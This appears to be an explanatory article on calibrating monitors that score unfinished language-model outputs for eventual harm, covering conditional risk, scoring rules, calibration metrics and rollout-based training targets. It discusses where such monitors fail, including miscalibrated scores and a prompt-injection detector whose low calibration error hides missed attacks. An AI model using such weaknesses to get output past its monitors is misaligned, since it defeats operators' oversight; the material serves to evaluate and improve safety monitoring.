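# Calibration of monitors that forecast harm from unfinished AI outputs

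## What does a monitor of an unfinished output predict?

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Companies that offer such models to the public usually run a *monitor*, a separate model or classifier that scores the text for harm. Some monitors score only the complete text. Others score it while the model is still writing, so their scores are forecasts of whether the finished text will be harmful. If a monitor gives a large number of unfinished answers a 20% chance of harm, about 20% of them should turn out harmful. Statisticians call this agreement between forecasts and frequencies *calibration*.

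### Why anyone scores half an answer

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text written so far. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats the step. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) represents the possible outputs as a tree. The root is the empty output, each branch is a token with its probability, and each leaf is a finished output. The probability of a finished output is the product of the branch probabilities along its path. The text written so far, the *prefix*, is one node of this tree. If the model reasons before it answers, the prefix may end partway through that reasoning, which is called the *chain of thought*.

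Long outputs take time to generate, so many services show the text as it is produced. OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming API responses* warns that partial completions "may be more difficult to evaluate", and the moderation scores that OpenAI offers alongside a generation arrive only once the full output is available. An operator whose filter needs the whole text must either show the text at once and withdraw it after the user has read it, or make the user wait for the filter to finish (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025, *From Judgment to Interference*). OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends waiting for the filter in compliance-critical uses and streaming in low-risk ones, where violating text may appear briefly.

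Some systems compromise by buffering the output. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode in which Amazon's service holds back chunks of a response and scans each before releasing it. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that buffers about one sentence, which the monitor checks while the model writes the next. A buffer reduces how much the user sees too early, but the monitor still scores a prefix.

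### The conditional risk

Fix a model, its sampling settings and a *judge*, meaning the classifier or person that labels a finished output harmful or harmless. The *conditional risk* after t tokens is then

C_t = P(finished output judged harmful | prompt, prefix up to t).

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines its target, C_t, as the share of the probability below the current node of the tree that ends at harmful leaves.

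Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked car, and the answer opens with "There are a few things to know before you start." The model begins its next sentence with "If" 70% of the time (as in "If the car is yours, call a locksmith") and with "First" 30% of the time. Harm follows in 2% of completions that continue with "If" and 62% of those that continue with "First". One token later, the conditional risk will therefore be either 0.02 or 0.62. Its current value is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.62 = 0.20. The conditional risk is a *martingale*, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything known now, equals its present value. By the end of the output, the risk has reached 0 or 1.

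A single completion is weak evidence about C_t, since four out of five completions of that opening would look fine. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that a model can refuse in one sample and still give non-negligible probability to continuations that lead to harm. Estimating the risk therefore requires many *rollouts*, which are completions sampled from the same prefix.

The probability also depends on everything the definition holds fixed. Huang and colleagues sample from the monitored model at temperature 1.0 (temperature controls how random the sampling is). Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, sample at 0.7 from a pool of four models and use a different judge. A forecast of 0.3 may therefore refer to different events for the two monitors.

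### Boundary detection, label copying and forecasting

Monitors with quite different targets all output a score between 0 and 1, which makes the targets easy to confuse.

*Boundary detection* means judging whether the text so far is already harmful. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, a family of open safety classifiers, does this, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how its developers made the training labels. For each prefix of an unsafe response, several models wrote continuations, or rollouts. If a safety classifier rated at least 85% of the results unsafe or controversial, a second model judged the prefix by itself, under instructions not to predict what would follow. The first token at which both checks flagged the prefix became the boundary, and that token and everything after it took the label of the whole response. The developers added the second check because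 rollouts "may overestimate the risk" of a token that is harmless in itself. A forecaster doesn't need this correction, because a harmless token that usually comes before harm does have a high conditional risk.

*Label copying* gives every prefix the label of the output it ended up in. *Forecasting* aims at C_t itself.

If 20 of 100 completions of the sentence about the locked car are harmful, the correct answer for boundary detection is still "safe" in all 100 cases, because the sentence itself contains nothing harmful. Label copying marks the sentence harmful in 20 cases and harmless in 80, although the text is identical. The correct forecast is a 0.20 probability of harm in every case.

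Boundary detection and forecasting can differ in either direction. Kavumba and colleagues give the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must", which a boundary detector may pass because no violation has appeared yet, even though most of its likely continuations are harmful. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which a streaming monitor may block the phrase "how to overdose" in a text about preventing overdoses. If a prefix already contains a violation, whether C_t equals 1 depends on the judge. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* assumes that every continuation of a harmful prefix is also harmful. But a judge that evaluates the whole output might find an early passage acceptable because of a later one, and C_t then stays below 1.

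Label copying, which gives each prefix the label of its finished output, is often criticized in this literature, but it suits forecasting better than boundary detection. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, consider two exchanges that share a harmless prefix, only one of which goes on to harm. Ordinary training on copied labels pushes the prediction for the shared prefix to 0.5, which they treat as an error because the prefix is harmless. It is an error if the monitor is meant to detect where harm begins, but as a forecast it is exactly right if half the continuations of that prefix end in harm. Each copied label records the outcome of one rollout, so the average of many such labels approaches the conditional risk. Kavumba and colleagues object that copying marks openers such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they occur in an unsafe completion. This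 is true of individual labels, but averaging many of them makes it much less of a problem.

The mix of cases in training data does cause errors, because the share of generations that end in harm, called the *base rate*, rarely matches that of real use. Li and colleagues built a dataset in which 12,837 of 29,082 responses, or 44%, are harmful. A monitor trained on such data with copied labels would predict about a 44% chance of harm for an opener equally common in harmful and harmless responses. If one generation in a thousand ends in harm in real use, the correct figure for that opener is about 0.1%. Long prefixes are also difficult because they almost never occur twice, so the monitor has no identical cases to average over and must generalise from similar ones.

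Several developers deliberately train their monitors to output something other than the conditional risk. Cunningham and colleagues give more weight in the training loss to tokens where the classifier is confident of harm, so a low score on a harmless prefix adds almost nothing to the loss even when the exchange later turns harmful. *Kelp* (2025) pushes the scores of early tokens towards "benign" and those of the last tokens towards the final label. These are reasonable choices when one false positive cuts off an answer, but they tend to hold early scores down, so a score of 0.01 from such a monitor does not mean a 1% chance of eventual harm. The monitor of Li and colleagues is a mixed case, because its token-level training labels mark the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences, a local property of the text, but in use the latest token's score serves as an estimate for the entire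 response.

### What the monitor has access to

Kavumba and colleagues' monitor uses only the text. Huang and colleagues' monitor also uses the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step, including those the model did not choose. Other monitors use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token. *ForeSight* (2026) predicts the finished response's label from the activations after the first token. OpenAI runs activation classifiers on two of its commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, in sensitive domains, where they can stop an unsafe answer during generation.

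A forecaster's *information set* is the information it uses, and each information set has its own correct probability. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. The correct probability that it is the two-headed coin is 2/3 for a person who saw the flip and 1/2 for a person who did not.

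Monitors can disagree in the same way. Suppose two models produce the opening sentence about the locked car equally often, and harm follows in 5% of cases with the first and 35% with the second. A text monitor that cannot tell which model is writing should output 20%. A monitor that can identify the model from its activations should output 5% for the first and 35% for the second. The two monitors disagree on every one of these prefixes, but both are calibrated. However, *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves that a larger information set improves the score of an ideal forecast unless the extra information leaves the forecast unchanged. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows that any calibrated forecast is the correct probability for some information set, though that set may be nearly empty.

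For a single known model, the prompt and prefix determine the next-token probabilities and the activations, apart from numerical noise. The text is therefore enough in principle, but recovering these values from it requires running the model, which a separate text classifier does not do. This qualifies Huang and colleagues' argument that a text-only monitor discards information about the possible continuations. Satopää and colleagues draw the relevant distinction between the information available to a forecaster and the part the forecaster uses.

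Some evidence suggests that different types of monitor use different parts of the available information. Cunningham and colleagues found that an activation classifier and a separate text classifier agreed less in how they ranked jailbreak attempts than two text classifiers did, and that combining the activation classifier with a text classifier caught more attacks than either alone. How to combine two forecasts depends on how much their information overlaps. Suppose two people think a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and each raises the probability that it is two-headed to 2/3 after seeing one flip land heads. If they saw the same flip, the best joint forecast is 2/3; if they saw different flips, it is 4/5.

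### Calibrated, sharp and discriminating

Calibration alone is a weak requirement, so *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) treats the sharper of two calibrated forecasters as better. *Sharpness* is how far the forecasts move from the base rate towards 0 or 1. *Resolution* is how much the actual frequency of harm differs between cases with different forecasts. *Discrimination* is how well the scores rank harmful cases above harmless ones, regardless of the scores' numerical values. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

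In a hypothetical set of 1,000 generations, 100 end in harm. An early warning sign, such as a list of tools, appears in 200 generations, including 80 of the harmful ones. The other 20 harmful generations are among the 800 without the sign. A monitor that outputs 40% when it detects the sign and 2.5% otherwise is calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.83.

- **Calibration fails alone** if the monitor outputs 80% and 5% instead. The ranking and the AUROC are the same as before, but only 40% of the cases given 80% end in harm.
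- **Sharpness fails alone** when harm is rare. Let 100 generations in 100,000 be harmful, with the sign as common as before within the harmful group and within the harmless group. The AUROC is still 0.83, but the calibrated forecasts are now 0.6% and 0.02%, and no case ever looks dangerous.
- **Discrimination fails** if the monitor outputs the base rate, 10%, for all of the original 1,000. It is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 0.5. Sharpness has gone as well, and this cannot be avoided, because a calibrated monitor whose forecasts differ must be separating riskier cases from safer ones.

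The usual summary scores measure different parts of this. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between mean forecast and observed frequency over groups of similar forecasts. It is zero for the monitor that always outputs 10%. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. It also rewards a monitor for giving higher forecasts to the outputs that turn out harmful than to the rest. It is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

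### What a probability adds to a flag

A monitor that outputs a probability is more useful than one that outputs only "stop" or "continue" when the operator has several possible actions with different losses. Suppose that letting a harmful output through causes a loss of 100 units, stopping a harmless one causes a loss of 5, and sending the text to a slower second check, assumed here never to err, causes a loss of 0.5. If the probability of harm is p, the average loss is 100p from continuing and 5(1 − p) from stopping. The average loss is lowest if the operator continues below 0.5%, escalates between 0.5% and 90%, and stops above 90%. If the loss from the second check rises to 2 units, the limits move to 2% and 60%. The operator can adopt the new limits without changing the monitor. A flag that shows only whether the risk exceeds 50% would not be enough to choose among the three actions in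 either case.

Deployed systems have such middle options. In the final design of Cunningham and colleagues, a low-compute classifier on activations screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. When they ran it on production traffic in December 2025, the first classifier escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Yu and colleagues' monitor has a third label, "uncertain", which lets an operator keep watching or intervene early. OpenAI's *Safety checks* lists delaying the stream as an initial, lower-consequence measure against suspected abuse.

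An operator who only wants to refuse a fixed share of chats doesn't need calibrated forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues call thresholds "calibrated" when they are set so that a classifier refuses 0.1% of a public collection of chats. Only the ranking of the scores matters here, because doubling every score and the threshold would leave the same chats refused. The values matter when the operator bases decisions on costs. If forecasts were twice the true risk, the operator in the example would pay for second checks from a true risk of 0.25%, half the level at which they are worth the money.

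An alarm threshold that looks strict for one prefix can be loose for a whole answer, because the monitor may score hundreds of prefixes before the answer ends, and any of those scores could cross the threshold. The *false alarm rate* is therefore the share of harmless answers, not prefixes, on which the monitor ever raises an alarm.

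## How do proper scores measure calibration and sharpness at one point in the text?

A monitor makes many forecasts for each answer, but only one at any given position. At token 50, for example, each answer that gets that far supplies one forecast, the monitor's output there, and one outcome, the judge's eventual label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). A rain forecast and the next day's weather form the same kind of pair, so the methods meteorologists use to check rain forecasts apply unchanged. Pooling several positions would complicate the analysis, because all the forecasts for one answer share its outcome.

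In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the early warning sign has appeared by token 50 in 80 of the 100 harmful answers and in 120 of the 900 harmless ones. The *constant monitor* outputs 0.10 every time. The *calibrated monitor* outputs 0.40 with the sign and 0.025 without it. The *overconfident monitor* detects the same sign but outputs 0.80 with it and 0 without it.

### Two proper scores and an improper one

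The Brier score of a forecast p is (p − y)², where y is the outcome. The *logarithmic score*, or log score, is −ln p if the answer turns out harmful and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Lower is better for both, and an evaluator averages each over the data set.

To see that the Brier score is proper, suppose the true probability of harm is q. The expected score of a forecast p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

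The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when p = q. The only best choice is therefore to state the true probability, which makes the score *strictly* proper. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) reaches the same result by setting the derivative to zero.

Absolute error, |p − y|, is an improper score because its expected value, q + (1 − 2q)p, is a straight line in p. Whenever q is below one half, the line slopes upwards and the best forecast is 0. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.40 expects an error of 0.48 from stating it and 0.40 from stating 0. On the 1,000 answers, the overconfident monitor has a mean absolute error of 0.132, slightly better than the calibrated monitor's 0.135, and a monitor that always outputs 0 beats both with 0.10. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and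 Estimation*, reject the analogous linear score for continuous quantities because, despite its intuitive appeal, it similarly encourages forecasters to exaggerate what they think most likely.

The Brier score ranks the three monitors sensibly. The calibrated monitor scores 0.0675, and the constant monitor scores 0.09. The overconfident monitor scores 0.10, which is worse than a monitor that ignores the text. Most of its loss comes from the 120 harmless answers that contain the sign, each of which has a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64.

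The log score is 0.228 for the calibrated monitor, 0.325 for the constant one and infinite for the overconfident one, which gave zero probability of harm to 20 answers that turned out harmful. Serious forecasters can also get an infinite log score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares four agencies' forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts have an infinite log score, but by the Brier score they beat one competitor and are the second-best calibrated of the four.

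The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected that the log score treats a forecast of zero for something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin". This objection is weaker when the event is a serious harm. In a million answers, a risk of 0.1% means 1,000 harmful answers and a risk of 0.01% means 100, so an operator has reason to care about small differences between small probabilities. A more practical problem is that the log score depends heavily on the small floor that developers often substitute for zeros. The overconfident monitor's log score would be 0.350 with a floor of 0.001 and 0.395 with a floor of 0.0001, while its Brier score would stay at 0.10. Anyone who publishes log scores should also publish the floor.

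### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Group the answers by forecast. Let group k hold a share w of the answers, with forecast p and observed frequency of harm q, and let b be the base rate. Averaging the identity from the proof of propriety over the groups gives

Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² + Σ w q(1 − q).

The last sum is the variance of outcomes within groups. It equals the total variance, b(1 − b), minus the variance between groups, Σ w(q − b)². Therefore

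Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − b)² + b(1 − b),

or calibration error minus resolution plus base-rate variance. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra in this form. The base-rate variance, 0.09 in the example, is the same for every monitor.

| | Constant (0.10) | Calibrated (0.40 / 0.025) | Overconfident (0.80 / 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.0325 |
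| Resolution | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.0675 | 0.10 |
| Log score | 0.325 | 0.228 | infinite |
| Mean absolute error | 0.18 | 0.135 | 0.132 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The calibrated and overconfident monitors rank the answers identically, so they have the same AUROC and the same resolution. But the overconfident monitor's calibration error is larger than its resolution, so the base rate would have been a better forecast. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses this comparison to decide whether a forecast is useful. The error is easy to correct here by replacing forecasts of 0.80 with 0.40 and forecasts of 0 with 0.025, which lowers the score to 0.0675 without changing what the monitor detects.

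Rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, show the same pattern in real data. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) scored 86 daily forecasts from the summer of 2016. The leading European weather model had more resolution (0.044) than two of its three competitors, but its calibration error was 0.066. Its Brier score was therefore 0.266, worse than the 0.244 (the base-rate variance) from always forecasting the summer's average frequency of rain. A purely statistical forecast had a calibration error of 0.017 and a Brier score of 0.206.

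Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score has such a decomposition, with its own measure of distance in place of squared error.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

A check of calibration alone can miss large differences between forecasters. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 forecasts of a continuous quantity by four forecasters. One knew the true distribution each time, one ignored all current information, and two distorted the truth in different ways. All four looked almost perfectly calibrated on a standard histogram test. The paper recommends maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means making forecasts as concentrated as possible while still matching the observed frequencies.

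Gneiting and colleagues conjecture that, for continuous quantities, maximizing sharpness subject to calibration leads to the ideal forecast. For a yes-or-no outcome, Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score shows exactly how sharpness improves a calibrated monitor's score. If a monitor is calibrated, the forecast p equals the observed frequency q in every group of outputs that received the same forecast. Its resolution is then the mean squared distance of its forecasts from the base rate, which measures sharpness. Each gain in sharpness lowers the Brier score by the same amount.

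Sharpness has no value without calibration. The forecasts' mean squared distance from the base rate is 0.106 for the overconfident monitor and 0.0225 for the calibrated one, yet the overconfident monitor has the worse score. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a developer can increase it at will by moving them farther from the base rate.

### Reliability diagrams and their bins

A *reliability diagram* plots the observed frequency of harm against the forecast. Points for a calibrated monitor lie on the diagonal. The overconfident monitor has one point far below the diagonal, at a forecast of 0.80 and a frequency of 0.40, and another slightly above it, at a forecast of 0 and a frequency of 0.025.

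Most real monitors almost never output the same number twice, so an analyst first has to sort the forecasts into bins. The bins can have equal width or hold equal numbers of cases (*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, 2022). The ECE weights each bin's calibration gap by the bin's share of the cases. For the overconfident monitor, the ECE is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.10.

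The ECE can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Suppose a monitor outputs 0.12 for half of the answers, of which 4% end in harm, and 0.18 for the other half, of which 26% do. In a single bin from 0.1 to 0.2, the mean forecast and the frequency of harm are both 15%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.15 raises the ECE to 0.08. Reliability diagrams are also sensitive to binning. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew one for a Niamey forecast with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three versions were drastically different.

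Making the bins very fine doesn't solve the problem. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proves that a forecaster can be arbitrarily close to perfect calibration and still have an ECE of almost one half. For example, if half of all answers are harmful, a monitor that always outputs 0.5 has an ECE of zero. If it instead outputs 0.501 for every harmful answer and 0.499 for every harmless one, its exact ECE is 0.499, even though each forecast has changed by only 0.001.

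Chance also inflates the ECE in small samples. Suppose a perfectly calibrated monitor gives 200 answers forecasts very close to 0.10, and we sort the answers into ten bins of 20. Each bin should contain two harmful answers on average, but some will contain none and others four. The expected ECE is about 0.05, half the overconfident monitor's true ECE. With 20,000 answers in ten bins, it falls to about 0.005. Two monitors' ECEs are therefore comparable only if the sample and the bins are the same, and even then a monitor that always outputs the base rate will have the best ECE.

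The ECE also doesn't show where in the range of forecasts the error lies. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) gives an example from detectors of *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in text that an application passes to a model. These detectors score inputs instead of unfinished outputs, but the arithmetic is the same. On a test with 60 attacks among 838 inputs, one version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 had an ECE of 0.062, low enough to seem well calibrated. But its scores for the attacks fell short of 1 by an average of 0.907. Biswas proves that if a detector confidently labels m attacks as safe in a test of N inputs, those misses add at most m/N to the ECE, so their effect on it shrinks toward zero as attacks become rarer.

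The detector's ECE of 0.062 is not reassuring, because a detector that output 0 for every input on this test would have an ECE of 60/838, or 0.072. Its gap of 0.907 on the attacks shows that it gave most of them very low scores, but a calibrated detector with little information might do the same. For example, a detector that always output the base rate would be perfectly calibrated, and its gap on the attacks would be 0.928.

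### Estimates without hand-picked bins

*Isotonic regression* derives the bins from the data, assuming that the risk never falls as the forecast rises. The algorithm sorts the cases by forecast and puts each in its own group. It then merges two neighboring groups whenever the one with lower forecasts has a higher frequency of harm. With forecasts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and outcomes of 0, 1, 0 and 1, the middle two cases merge into a group with a frequency of 0.5, and the fitted risks are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

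Dimitriadis and colleagues plot these fitted risks in place of binned frequencies and also use them to decompose the mean score. Calibration error is how much the mean score improves when the fitted risks replace the original forecasts, and resolution is how much better the fitted risks score than the base rate. The parts add up exactly and are never negative, which earlier methods could not guarantee for forecasts that take many different values.

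Isotonic regression also fits noise in small samples, as the four-case example suggests, so Dimitriadis and colleagues add a *consistency band* to the diagram. They simulate outcomes many times as if every forecast probability were exactly right, refit the curve each time, and mark the range that contains 90% of the curves. Only departures outside the band count as evidence of miscalibration. The method assumes that cases are independent, or at least exchangeable. Fifty answers to the same prompt meet that condition less well than answers to fifty different prompts, so an evaluator with repeated prompts would need to resample whole prompts.

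Another approach is to measure how far the forecasts would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. That distance is only 0.001 for the monitor that outputs 0.499 and 0.501. According to *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), the *smooth calibration error* approximates a version of this distance up to a constant factor. It is the largest average of w(p)(y − p) over all weighting functions w whose values and slopes stay between −1 and 1. Because the slope is limited, nearby forecasts get similar weights, so tiny changes in the forecasts can no longer cause large jumps in the error.

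In *Smooth ECE*, Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) offer a related measure with an accompanying diagram. They average the differences y − p over neighbouring forecasts, using bell-shaped weights, and then compute the ECE of the smoothed values. The width of the bell needs no tuning because the method sets it equal to the resulting error (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025).

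Resolution still needs to be checked alongside these measures, because the constant monitor gets a perfect value on all of them. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that Smooth ECE plots made it hard to compare two methods of recalibration because they do not show sharpness. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) shows how misleading calibration error can be on its own. It tested seven image classifiers on a collection with 100 equally common classes, so the base rate of each class was 1%. Recalibration with fixed bins reduced the average calibration error from 0.00039 to 0.00003. It also raised the Brier score from 0.0033 to 0.0087, close to the 0.0099 of a constant forecast, and the share of correctly classified images fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. An earlier study had judged the same method the best because it looked only at calibration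 error. A smoothed form of isotonic regression reduced the calibration error less, to 0.00033, but preserved the resolution and slightly improved the Brier score.

### Why scores for rare harms look alike

A Brier score means little without the base rate. The constant forecast scores 0.09 if 10% of answers end in harm and about 0.001 if 0.1% do, without any better forecasting. A *skill score* corrects for this by measuring improvement relative to a reference forecast, usually the base rate:

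skill = 1 − (monitor's score / reference score).

A perfect monitor has a skill of 1, and the constant monitor has a skill of 0. In the example, the calibrated monitor has a skill of 0.25, and the overconfident monitor has a skill of −0.11.

In the rare-harm version of the example, where 100 answers in 100,000 end in harm and the calibrated forecasts are about 0.6% and 0.02%, the calibrated monitor's Brier score is only 0.0000038 below that of the constant monitor. Its skill has dropped from 25% to 0.4%. Even among the answers with the sign, 99.4% are harmless, so any calibrated forecast from this sign gives the harmful answers a low probability. Each harmful answer therefore has a squared error of nearly 1, whichever forecast the monitor makes. The log score is more sensitive to ratios between small probabilities, and it puts the calibrated monitor's skill at 14%, compared with 30% at the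 higher base rate.

A score difference in the sixth decimal place can still be real. At the 10% base rate, the calibrated monitor's expected advantage over the constant one reaches twice its standard error after about 150 answers, of which about 15 are harmful. At the 0.1% base rate, this takes about 22,000 answers, of which about 22 are harmful. The number of harmful cases therefore matters far more than the size of the score difference. Telling closely matched forecasters apart takes much more data. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) compares two forecasters of baseball games using intervals for the score difference that remain valid however often an analyst checks them. Betting odds beat the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight, but the evidence became clear only after about 10,000 games.

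Equal-width bins are especially poor for rare harms. With ten bins, all the forecasts in the 0.1% example fall into the lowest one. A monitor that output 0 for answers with the warning sign and 0.115% for the rest would rank the answers backwards, yet its ECE would be exactly zero. Isotonic regression groups forecasts only by their order, so its estimate of this monitor's resolution would be zero.

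If a Brier score covers only the harmful answers and leaves out the harmless majority, the best possible forecast is always 1, so a monitor that forecasts 1 for every answer gets a perfect score. Such a score is useful only alongside a measure of false positives. Biswas reports a Brier score of this type for attacks, together with a measure of false positives.

Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, because the reference score in the denominator can also depend on the outcomes. For the Brier skill score, the possible gain from misreporting shrinks toward zero as the number of independent forecasts grows. Skill scores also depend on the population, so a score from a test set with many harmful answers does not apply to ordinary traffic.

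### Putting weight on the thresholds that matter

Suppose an operator faces the same losses as before, 100 units for a missed harm and 5 for a needless stop, but has no second check. Stopping an answer then gives the lower expected loss whenever the risk of harm exceeds 5/105, or 4.8%. On the original 1,000 answers, an operator using the constant monitor would stop everything and lose 4,500 units. With either the calibrated or the overconfident monitor, the operator would lose 2,600, because the two monitors' forecasts fall on the same sides of the threshold. If the loss from a needless stop were only 1 unit, the threshold would fall to about 1%. An operator using the constant or calibrated monitor would then stop everything and lose 900. With the overconfident monitor, the operator would let through 20 harmful answers that had forecasts of 0, and lose 2,120.

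Miscalibration therefore worsens the operator's decision only when the operator's threshold lies between the forecast and the true risk. An *elementary score* measures performance at one threshold θ. The penalty is 2θ for stopping a harmless answer and 2(1 − θ) for letting a harmful one continue. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that every proper score is a weighted mixture of elementary scores, apart from technical exceptions. The Brier score weights all thresholds from 0 to 1 equally. The log score uses weights proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which grow without limit as θ approaches 0 or 1.

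The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, which suits few operators who guard against severe harm. The overconfident monitor's Brier score is 0.0325 worse than the calibrated monitor's. Of that gap, 0.0320 comes from thresholds between 40% and 80%, and only 0.0005 comes from thresholds below 2.5%, where the overconfident monitor's forecasts of 0 let harmful answers through. An operator who would stop an answer at a 1% risk cares almost entirely about errors at those low thresholds.

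One remedy is a *Murphy curve*, which plots the mean elementary score at every threshold. The area under the curve is the Brier score, and if one monitor's curve lies below another's everywhere, it is at least as good for every operator. If the curves cross, the better monitor depends on the operator's threshold. An operator who knows the range that threshold falls in can average the elementary scores over that range alone. With equal weights on thresholds from 0 to 5%, the calibrated monitor scores 0.00175 and the other two tie at 0.00225, although the ordinary Brier score ranks the overconfident monitor last. The restricted score is still proper but no longer strictly proper, because for a given outcome it gives every forecast above 5% the same score. It therefore cannot show whether a forecast of 80% should have been 40%.

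## How can the true risk of an unfinished output be estimated?

A language model can continue the same prefix any number of times, so an evaluator of monitors can observe many outcomes for one forecast, whereas a weather forecaster observes only one. The evaluator keeps the prompt and prefix fixed, samples N completions, has the judge label each one, and uses the share labeled harmful to estimate the conditional risk C. If the judge labels 3 of 16 completions of the opening about the locked car harmful, the estimate is 19%.

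The share of rollouts that are harmful equals the true risk C on average, with a standard error of √(C(1 − C)/N) for N rollouts. At a true risk of 20%, 16 rollouts give a standard error of 10 percentage points, so estimates of 6% and 31% are both unsurprising. Small risks are harder to estimate because most samples contain no harmful completions. At a true risk of 1%, 85% of 16-rollout samples contain none, and such a sample is compatible, at the 95% level, with any risk up to about 17%.

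### How two monitors get their training targets

Kavumba and colleagues take prompts and responses from four public safety data sets and cut the responses at many positions. Four models (Llama 3 in its 8B and 70B sizes, Qwen2.5 in its 7B and 72B sizes) each write four continuations of every prefix at temperature 0.7. A safety classifier, Qwen3Guard-8B in its strict setting, scores the 16 results, and their mean score is the training target. Only prefixes from unsafe prompts are continued, because safe prompts in these data sets never have unsafe responses. At the last token, the target is instead the data set's own label, so it can change abruptly there if the label and the classifier disagree.

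After a model has written between 5 and 20 tokens, Huang and colleagues sample 16 completions from that same model at temperature 1.0. They judge the completions with CalibEval, a classifier they trained because commercial moderation services would have been slow and expensive. Each completion runs to at most 512 tokens, so they do not count any harm that would have come later.

A pool of four models estimates the average of their risks. If those risks are 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%, the average is 20%, which is wrong for every model in the pool. A text monitor that can't identify which model is writing does need an average, but it should weight each model's risk by the probability that the model wrote the prefix. In the earlier example, the two models had risks of 5% and 35%. If the second model wrote the prefix nine times as often as the first, the correct forecast would be 32%, but an equally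 weighted pool would still give 20%.

Kavumba and colleagues use a mixture of generators so that the targets depend less on any one model's behavior. When they built the targets from Llama 3 8B alone, the resulting monitor intervened in time on 93.8% of the unsafe responses in a timing benchmark, compared with 85.9% when they used Qwen2.5 7B alone. The researchers also advise against generators that refuse too often, because refusals lower the targets. That is sensible for a general-purpose monitor, but if the monitored model usually refuses after a given prefix, a low target is correct.

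Temperature also changes the risk. Suppose the probabilities in the locked-car example, 70% for "If" and 30% for "First", are for temperature 1.0. At 0.7 they become 77% and 23%, and the risk falls from 20% to 16%, even if nothing changes after that token.

Kavumba and colleagues also tried combining the 16 verdicts by taking their maximum instead of their mean. With yes-or-no verdicts, the maximum is 1 whenever at least one completion is harmful, which happens 56% of the time for a prefix with a 5% risk. The monitor trained on maxima missed fewer unsafe responses (3.8% instead of 4.9%) but flagged more harmless ones (6.8% instead of 4.5%, on a test full of harmless text that looks suspicious). An operator might accept that trade-off, but the monitor's scores would no longer be estimates of C.

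### The noise floor

Rollouts also change the meaning of a Brier score. Let D be the harmful share among N rollouts and p a forecast made without seeing them. D has mean C and variance C(1 − C)/N, so the expected squared error is

E(D − p)² = (C − p)² + C(1 − C)/N.

With N = 1, this is the ordinary Brier score. Increasing N does not change the first term but shrinks the second. The second term is the *noise floor*, the score of a monitor whose forecasts exactly match the true risk. At a risk of 20%, the noise floor is 0.16 when forecasts are scored against single outcomes and 0.01 when they are scored against averages of 16 rollouts.

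Scores from the two methods are therefore not comparable. If the true risk in the example of 1,000 answers is exactly 40% with the warning sign and 2.5% without it, the overconfident monitor would score 0.037 against 16 rollouts per answer. That looks far better than the calibrated monitor's 0.0675 against single outcomes, although the overconfident monitor is the worse forecaster.

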